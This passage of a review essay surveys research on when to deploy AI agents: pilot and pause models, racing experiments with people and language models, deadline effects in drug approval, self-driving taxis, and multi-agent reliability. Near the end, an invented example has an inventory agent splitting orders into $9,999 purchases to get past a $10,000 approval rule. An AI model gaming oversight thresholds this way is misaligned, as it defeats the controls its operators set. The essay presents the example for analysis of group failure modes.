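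Now suppose that every possible value of *M* rises by the same small amount. An installed system gains only the share ρ of this improvement. An organisation that waited gains all of it, but only if it ends up deploying. Faster progress therefore favours waiting over deployment when

*k*₀ × Pr(*Ak*₀*M* > *I*) > ρ(*k*₀ + *d*),

where Pr means the probability of what is in the brackets. It favours piloting over deployment when

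(*k*₀ + ℓ) × Pr(*A*(*k*₀ + ℓ)*M* > *I*) > ρ(*k*₀ + *d*).

With μ_M at 1.8 and ρ at 0.2, the right-hand side of both conditions is 0.2. An organisation that waited without running a pilot would deploy only if *M* exceeded 2.5. The chance of that is about 5%, and the left-hand side is 0.04. After a pilot, *M* needs to exceed only 1.67. The chance of that is 57%, and the left-hand side is 0.69. A little more progress therefore strengthens the case for piloting but weakens the case for waiting. The value of waiting rises by more than the value of deployment only if progress is much faster. As μ_M goes from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of waiting rises by 0.146 and the value of deployment by 0.114.

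Tewari gives several limits on these results. The model has only two dates, treats AI as equally good at everything, and fixes the amount of learning in advance, though people might learn little from a real pilot or find that the project is hopeless. It also assumes that building a system that can absorb progress costs nothing extra, and it includes rivals only as a fixed cost of delay. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the subject.

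The model's biggest gap for safety is that its payoffs are purely commercial. An agent that quietly overcharges strangers counts as a success if it makes money. The model can show why a careful company might find a pilot profitable, but not whether the pilot makes anyone safer. Adding harm to the payoffs would probably strengthen the case for pilots in which a person approves each action, since these expose fewer people to the agent's mistakes than full deployment does.

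### Lessons that go out of date

Whether an organisation pilots an agent or starts with a simpler one, the lessons are useful only if they still hold later. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds this into a model of one AI lab under a regulator's rules. It keeps the 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe from Gan's racing model, but leaves the race out. Safety knowledge *S* still multiplies the hazard by exp(−*S*), but some of it can now go out of date:

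rate of change of *S* = σ(*F*) × *y*(*s*) − *d* × (rate of change of *F*) × *S*.

Capability *F* goes from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The first term is learning. σ(*F*) is what a month of safety research adds when the lab gives it the usual share of computing power, and *y*(*s*) adjusts this for a different share *s*. The second term is loss. In this model, knowledge goes out of date because the lab builds a different kind of system, not because time passes, and *d* now sets how quickly this happens. After capability rises by Δ*F*, a fraction exp(−*d*Δ*F*) of the old knowledge still applies.

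Suppose the lab pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, so that the lab learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. With the paper's figures, this adds about 2.23 to *S*. If all of that knowledge lasts, it cuts the final model's hazard to 11% of what it would have been. If half of it lasts, the hazard falls only to 33%.

A later pause has two advantages: stronger models may make safety research more productive, and less of what the lab learns will go out of date before the end. But the lab does its earlier development without the extra protection. It also spends the pause running a more dangerous model, so it builds up more state hazard. Gan compares the two effects:

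| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that lasts to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

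Waiting to pause makes much difference only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, good timing adds only 3 points, while losing half the knowledge subtracts 12 to 16, so how much of the knowledge lasts matters more here than when the lab pauses.

A limit on the monthly hazard can also change when a pause should start. In the last case in the table, a limit of 0.15 a month rules out the start time that would otherwise be best. The pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too little of its protection lasts to keep the final models within the limit, and if it starts later, the lab has already exceeded the limit. All of these figures rest on assumptions, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

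The same reasoning applies to simple-first deployment, where the change is from one agent to several rather than a rise in capability. Suppose the furniture maker runs its purchasing agent alone for three months and learns to prevent 80% of the mistakes the agent makes by itself. If such mistakes cause three quarters of the failures once the checking and payment agents are connected, the wait prevents 60% of all failures. If they cause only a quarter, it prevents 20%.

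Tewari's numbers support the same conclusion. With μ_M at 1.8 and ρ at 0.2, a pilot is worth 0.117. If only half of its lessons apply to the full system, ℓ falls to 0.2, the pilot is worth about −0.045, and the organisation would do better to wait. The value of deploying a simple system first therefore depends largely on how much of what it teaches applies to complex ones. If little does, the furniture maker would learn more from a trial of all three agents together, with a person approving every payment, than from another three months with one agent.

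### Waiting in a race

The effect of waiting also depends on what rivals do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state waits unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the trailing state is not far behind, it may gamble on deploying a technology it barely understands, because that is its best chance of winning. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

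Waiting for safety research can also backfire. Suppose two states could each deploy a powerful system, but neither does because it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 10% and one of the states then deploys the system, the risk of disaster rises from zero to 10%. Stafford and colleagues find that this response, called risk compensation, can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technology.

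The model is about states competing for military advantage, and an ordinary company has less reason to gamble. The closest parallel is probably a developer that has fallen somewhat behind and fears being shut out of the market. Risk compensation seems likely in ordinary companies too. A firm that buys better monitoring might let its payment agent handle larger sums because of it.

### The case for learning from use

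OpenAI has long defended releasing systems early and in small steps, and fixing what goes wrong, rather than waiting. It calls this iterative deployment. It argues that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a model, that society adapts to AI only by living with it, and that long delays make the eventual jump larger and harder to absorb. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells what it releases, but the argument deserves an answer.

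*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) takes a model of slow adoption like Acemoglu and Lensman's and changes one assumption, so that people discover harm only by using the technology. The more they use it, the more likely they are to discover any harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using a technology everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 1 but has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 3. The average result is a loss of 0.05, so someone who expected to learn nothing would not use it. But full use for one period reveals whether the technology is harmful. Suppose also that people can withdraw it if it is. There is a 65% chance that it proves safe and brings another 1 in the next period. If that later benefit is weighted by 0.9, trying the technology is worth 0.535 in total, while waiting is worth 0 because it reveals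 nothing.

The reply is that some harms can't be undone. A company can recover a mistaken refund, but it can't recover customer data that its agent has emailed to a stranger. If people can't withdraw the technology in this example, full use loses 0.095. The best choice is then to use it in about 46% of cases, which is worth about 0.09. If the chance of damage is 40% instead of 35%, a trial that people can reverse is still worth 0.34, but one they can't reverse isn't worth running at any size. (These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's manuscript, because some of its printed formulas contain algebra slips.)

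So learning from use is a good reason for early trials that an operator can reverse, but a much weaker one for irreversible trials. It is also a poor reason to deploy before monitoring works, because a company that can't detect bad refunds, for example, won't learn much from paying them.

The argument about larger jumps is harder to judge. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the lab moves faster when it resumes. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the lab later spends less time with dangerous models. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. But Gan assumes that making the same progress faster is no more dangerous in itself. If a sudden jump is worse than several small steps, as OpenAI's argument implies, even an early pause could raise the risk.

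Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a regulator that doesn't know how a firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how much the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The cap allows small releases but keeps the firm from scaling up fully before slower evidence arrives. However, the proof assumes that a technology can never be scaled back, so the result applies less to agents that a company can switch off.

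### What would have to be measured

Much of the disagreement is about facts that someone could check:

- How many problems only use reveals. Researchers could take failures that users discovered after past releases and see whether tests available beforehand would have caught them. The more they would have caught, the weaker the case for learning from use.
- How much carries over. An operator could fix the faults it finds in a single agent, connect that agent to others, and count how many of the group's failures disappear compared with an unfixed version.
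- How much of the damage an operator can undo, and how quickly it notices. This takes records of attempts to reverse agents' mistakes, including the failed ones.
- What a month of waiting buys. Evaluators could freeze an agent's task and permissions, then measure how much newer safety methods reduce its serious failures.
- Whether large jumps are worse than small ones. Developers could compare serious failures after one big upgrade with the total after several smaller ones that reach the same capability, allowing for how many people used each version.

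The last of these will be the hardest to measure, because developers choose when to make large releases and may test them more carefully. Nobody can collect failure rates for the worst harms without letting the failures happen, so any estimate will have to come from near misses and tests in which the agent can do no real damage.

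## Experiments and natural experiments on competition and care

Race models assume that people give up some safety when a rival might get ahead. Researchers have begun to test this by paying people to play out a race. Older evidence also comes from science, medicine and self-driving cars, which have records of both how fast people worked and how well the work turned out.

### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched people online in pairs and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points,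 worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Each round also paid a few points:

| A player's own payoff | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

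Under these rules, a player can gain a lot from a little recklessness. Suppose two players in the 90% group both choose Safe for nine rounds. They tie and earn 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points. But if both play Unsafe throughout, they tie again and expect only about 7 points each.

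Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how often those people played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group.

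The share was higher in the 10% group, at 64.0%, but the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607, which gives an odds ratio of

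*e*^0.607 ≈ 1.83.

If a player whose own last move was Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, the chance would be about 65% after the rival played Unsafe. A simpler version of the model gives an odds ratio of 2.4. The type of model the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives only 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

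The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the analysis, each extra step a player is ahead cuts their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and the result barely reaches statistical significance. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe, possibly because playing Unsafe was how they got ahead.

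The experiment also has no group without a rival, so it can't show how much competition reduces care. Tiokhin and Derex compared players with and without rivals in a 2019 experiment in which players gathered evidence before guessing the answer to a puzzle. Players who competed to answer first gathered less evidence and made more mistakes.

A game played for £2 can show that people with no special taste for risk will cut corners in a race, and that a rival's recklessness may make a player more reckless too, but it can't show how often companies behave this way. An executive has far more to lose than a participant, but also has lawyers, engineers and a board to consult, and can talk to rivals or regulators. In the game, even the smallest lead wins the entire prize, which is rarely true of a market. A setback also hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game leaves out harm to strangers,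 where the models predict that competition will do the most damage.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Both researchers who ran the human experiment were on the team. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

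People varied much more than any one model did. A computer analysis sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human players used all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model played Unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is sensible, because two players who always choose Unsafe expect slightly more than two who always choose Safe when the maximum risk is 10% (about 61 points each instead of 59) and far less when it is 90%.

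Instructions had a large effect on how the models played. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of their company's executive, with six levels of appetite for risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that isn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Larger models would probably do better, but the study doesn't include this test for them.

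Language models are therefore poor substitutes for executives in this kind of research. The results matter more for companies that let agents bid, negotiate or set prices against competitors. A sentence in its instructions might make such an agent cautious or reckless, so a company that tested it under one description of its role would learn little about how it behaves under another.

### Scientists racing to publish

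*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, a field where real careers are at stake. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when each team collected its data and when it submitted the result. The archive also has objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. Most scientists in the field want to publish first.

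Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they used each project's promise as a stand-in. They measured promise by predicting how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

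Scientists were racing another team on almost 10% of the more promising structures, compared with about 6% of the less promising ones. Structures took about 21 months to finish on average. Scientists finished the more promising ones over two months sooner than the less promising ones, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to work out. Controlling for the size and complexity of the molecule reduces the gap only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.61 standard deviations. Also comparing structures from the same head of laboratory reduces it to 0.45. But the difference in speed then shrinks to just over a month and is no longer statistically significant, which counts against the idea that haste explains the whole gap.

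Structural genomics groups provide a better check, because they receive federal money to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty alone explained why work on promising proteins is of lower quality, the drop in quality should be just as large in these groups. Hill and Stein found that it was smaller. They also ran a survey that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks, though survey answers may not match what people do in a laboratory.

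Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

Losing a race to publish first harms scientists less than they might fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. Scientists still have reason to rush if the consequences of poor work fall mostly on others, since the team that publishes a rough protein structure gets the credit even when someone else has to correct it.

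This is the best evidence here that competition itself lowers quality, and the mechanism could apply to software agents. A developer also gets credit for arriving early, and its customers may not see the checks it skipped. Updating a released agent costs much less than running a new experiment on a protein. But a poor refund agent keeps paying bad refunds until someone notices, while a poor protein structure can sit in an archive without hurting anyone.

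### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A company might also cut its checks short because a launch date is close, whether or not a rival influenced that date. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a possible test. Since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on most applications by a fixed date. In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to later leave the market for safety reasons or receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

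The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to having missed "four or five" black box warnings, but said that the agency's own records had missed others, and released his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005:

| | Drugs approved near a deadline (88) | Other drugs (226) |
|---|---|---|
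| Safety problems, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Safety problems, corrected | 15% | 5% |

The corrections cut the ratio from almost five to about three. The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of disputed warnings can change the result substantially. A standard calculation gives a range of 2 to 18 percentage points for the 10-point gap, so the gap probably isn't due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

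It is also unclear whether the deadlines caused the problems. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review, so it reaches the deadline, and it may later turn out to be dangerous. Drugs that reached the deadline would then be riskier on average even if the deadline itself had no effect. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse if there was any question about safety. Carpenter replied that the deadlines were "kind of stand-ins for pressure" to approve.

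The argument continued for years. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a larger dataset and found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these approvals again had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had replied to the original study in 2008, so both sides had a stake in the result.

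Another study avoids some of this difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the share an even spread would give. Approvals also jumped at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. In the American data, adverse effects were about twice as common for end-of-year approvals, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review.

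Finishing a drug's review in December seems unlikely in itself to make the drug more dangerous. But reviewers choose which applications to finish before the holidays, and may leave the doubtful ones until then, so this comparison isn't a true experiment either.

None of these regulators was competing with anyone, so the drug studies are evidence about the effects of deadlines, not competition. They are most relevant to the people in a company who decide whether an agent is ready. If a company announces that its refund agent will launch on 1 March, whoever must approve the monitoring in late February is in a similar position to a drug reviewer near a deadline. Competition could produce the same pressure by leading the company to choose an earlier date, but the drug studies can't show how often that happens.

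### Cruise, Waymo and the cost of waiting

Self-driving taxis are closer to AI agents than proteins or pills are, because they also act on their own among the public. In August 2023, California regulators allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

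Waymo expanded in stages. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix, where the roads are wide and the weather is dry, in 2020. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service that November. Kusano and colleagues, a team at Waymo, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Serious crashes are rare, so the margin of error is wide, and the company was assessing its own product. A good average can also hide particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

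Waymo expanded in stages and outlasted Cruise, which expanded faster, but with only two companies nobody can separate the effect of the staged rollout from other causes. The two competed in the same city under the same regulators, so competition alone can't explain why one moved faster. Waymo also had a head start of several years, different technology and a very rich parent company. Cruise withdrew after a single unusual accident, which a human driver began, and its withdrawal had much to do with how it dealt with regulators afterwards. The comparison does show that a company can expand slowly in a competitive market and survive, and that a company can lose everything it gained by moving fast after one bad failure.

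Delaying a safer technology can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in almost all of the scenarios they examined, sometimes more than half a million over several decades. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so as a rough estimate, if cars that are 10% safer did a tenth of the driving and deaths fell in proportion, about 400 fewer people would die each year. Experience on the road also makes later versions safer, so starting earlier brings those versions sooner.

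This is an argument against waiting for near-perfection. It does not justify deploying cars before they are safer than human drivers, or before the company knows whether they are. It is also weaker if an early accident turns the public against the technology or leads regulators to ban it, because later cars then can't save the lives they would have saved. Cruise's withdrawal suggests this could happen, although California allowed Waymo to keep operating.

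The argument could apply to a software agent that does a job people already do badly. If clerks get 4% of refunds wrong and an agent gets 3% wrong, a company that waits for an agent with no errors makes more mistakes in the meantime. But the company has to know both numbers. Police, insurers and regulators have counted car crashes for decades, whereas few companies have measured how often their clerks get refunds wrong. A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee smaller losses. A clerk who misreads a rule might lose a few hundred dollars before a colleague notices, but an agent could repeat the same error for every customer overnight.

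Waymo's expansion was also slow partly because a taxi company has to buy cars, build depots and map streets, so it learns about one city before it can serve ten. A developer can make an AI agent available to millions of people in a day. Unless the developer limits the number of users, it will have no period of learning from limited service like Waymo's years around Phoenix.

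## Tests of whether reliable single agents make reliable groups

Suppose the furniture maker has run its purchasing agent alone for months, and the agent now gets each step of its work right 95% of the time. The company then divides a larger job into ten steps and shares them among several agents, each as good as the first. If errors are independent and any error spoils the job, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

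0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A checking agent can recover most of the loss. If it corrects four errors in five and never rejects correct work, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

The checker's value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agents it checks. Suppose half of the agents' errors come from a blind spot that the checker shares. It catches none of those and 80% of the rest, so 3% of steps still go wrong and the job succeeds only 74% of the time.

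Shared errors can make a chain of agents more reliable if it has no checker. When all ten steps tend to fail on the same jobs, such as orders in a foreign currency, the chain succeeds more often than the 60% expected if the steps failed independently. In the extreme case, all the failures fall on the same one job in twenty, and the chain succeeds 95% of the time. But shared errors weaken checking and voting, which work only when one agent is right while another is wrong.

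Agents can also make each other perform worse. Tests of single agents mostly use correct inputs, but an agent in a chain may receive a wrong number from the previous agent and treat it as fact. The job has already failed by then, but the damage can still grow, as it did after the forecasting agent misread its bar chart.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share mistakes often enough to undo much of the benefit of having several of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. When researchers average *N* estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as good as that of

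*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For two different models the correlation was 0.591, and by the same formula thirty estimates from different models would be worth about 1.7.

Other kinds of task give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of a model on judgements about a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. With Claude models, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as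 they would have been if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removed only part of the excess, because some situations were hard for all of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. So a company that upgrades all of its agents to the same, more accurate model will probably see fewer errors, but the agent that checks the others' work may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

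### Whether single agents are reliable yet

Simple-first deployment also needs single agents that can meet a demanding standard. To see how close they are, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and pay refunds. They kept only the 26 τ-bench tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified.

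Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was.

Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. Over two years of releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. On τ-bench, the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

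The overall reliability score is a rough guide, however. Only a ninth of it depends on whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently. Another two ninths depend on how well the agent handles tool failures and format changes. Most models were already near the maximum on those measures, so the overall score had less room to rise. The inconsistent results are the more worrying finding for anyone planning to deploy an agent.

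Rabanser and colleagues tested only single agents, but one of their results probably matters more in groups. Models varied widely in how much their performance dropped when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In a group, other agents write part of each agent's instructions, and they may word the same request differently every time.

### Groups and single agents on the same tasks

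The largest direct comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in four kinds of group:

- Independent agents work separately, and software joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised agents report to a coordinator, which divides up the work and checks the results.
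- Decentralised agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid groups have a coordinator, but their agents can also exchange messages directly.

Six sets of tasks gave 260 combinations. The last two sets left out one model, which had been withdrawn. Groups and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total budget of text to generate. Without an equal budget, a group might do better just because it used four times as much computing power.

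The table shows average success rates, some of them calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent group | Group with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

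Financial analysis splits up easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and a coordinator combines what they find. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent can make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A group might assign each step to a different agent, then use up much of its budget on messages between them.

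Single agents did much better at planning than at financial analysis, but groups of the same models did far worse than single agents at planning. An operator who used single-agent scores to decide where to introduce groups would have chosen badly. On average across all tasks and kinds of group, using a group barely changed performance (−0.3%).

Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, operators who wait for excellent single agents would often have little reason to build a group. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the last two sets of tasks, but those sets had only 20 tasks each. The statistical term behind the rule is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same set of tasks, and six sets are few to generalise from.

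The tests are also limited by their older models and short trials. The newest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each trial averaged only 4,800 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents in late 2026 often work for hours, which gives them more time to exchange messages.

### The figure of 17.2

Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent groups and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator. The first figure could be read to mean that uncoordinated groups fail 17 times as often as single agents.

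That is impossible here. Single agents failed just over half of the tasks, so even a group that failed every task would fail less than twice as often. The 17.2 comes from a different measure, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the text agents produce while working. They describe it as the extra work that coordination failures cause. This is also hard to interpret, because they counted no coordination failures in the independent groups, which never coordinate.

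Error amplification in the ordinary sense is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a ratio below 1 means the group fails less often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their success rates imply a wider range across tasks, from about 0.6 for financial analysis with a coordinator to 1.9 for planning by independent agents.

The larger factors also explain little about which groups succeed. In a regression that predicts success from the model, the task and several measures of coordination, the coefficient for amplification is 0.014, with a *p*-value of 0.658. If amplification made no difference, an effect at least this large would still appear about two thirds of the time. This isn't strong evidence against amplification, because Kim and colleagues gave every group of the same kind the same factor. The regression therefore has only five values of amplification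 and can't easily separate its effect from other differences between the kinds of group.

Groups with a coordinator did better than independent groups on five of the six sets of tasks, so coordinators probably catch some errors. But the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 shouldn't be used to estimate how often a real group will fail.

### A vote among three models

Voting is the simplest way to make agents check one another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a task with a clear right answer, reading the official hazard statements for a chemical from a page of the European Chemicals Agency's website. Three models read the pages for nine substances ten times each, and software kept every statement that a majority reported.

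| | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that four fifths of real requests would be harder ones, about substances with more than one hazard statement. The vote did far better than the worst model and somewhat better than the middle one, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. Voting is still useful as protection against choosing a poor model, because a company may not know in advance which of its models is best.

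The software that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability *v*, and at least two agents fail together with probability Φ, then

chance of system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*)Φ.

Adding agents can reduce Φ but not *v*. In the study's model, a vote counter that failed 5% of the time would raise the system's failure rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which is about the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The only failed vote in the experiment came from a weakness of this kind. A server error kept one model's reply from arriving, so the vote could succeed only if the other two agreed, and one of them had left out a statement.

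Nine substances is a small sample. Ten runs on one substance aren't ten independent tests, and Gemini's seven failures all came from the same substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped too much to tell them apart. The models were also small. The study is better evidence for its method of comparing a group with the best single agent and also testing the voting software than for any particular failure rate.

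### Six ways for safe agents to form an unsafe group

Success rates can show that a group does worse than its members, but not why. Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, describe six ways in which a group can fail even though one organisation controls all of its agents. Their examples are invented, but they make the differences clear:

- Cascading errors. One agent's mistake passes down the chain and grows, as with the misread bar chart.
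- Failed communication. After a power cut, an agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A public relations agent takes this to mean that it is fixed and tells residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout.
- Monoculture. A bank's five fraud-detection agents all come from the same base model. Fraudsters find wording that this model misclassifies, and all five agents approve the transactions.
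- Conformity. One agent on a marketing panel pushes for a social media campaign. The others agree instead of raising better options, so the plan leaves out trade shows and business partnerships.
- Failure to anticipate other agents. A forecast predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. One agent orders a huge stock while another raises the price by 250%, and nobody buys them.
- Conflicting goals. One agent's target is to keep shelves full and another's is to save cash. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

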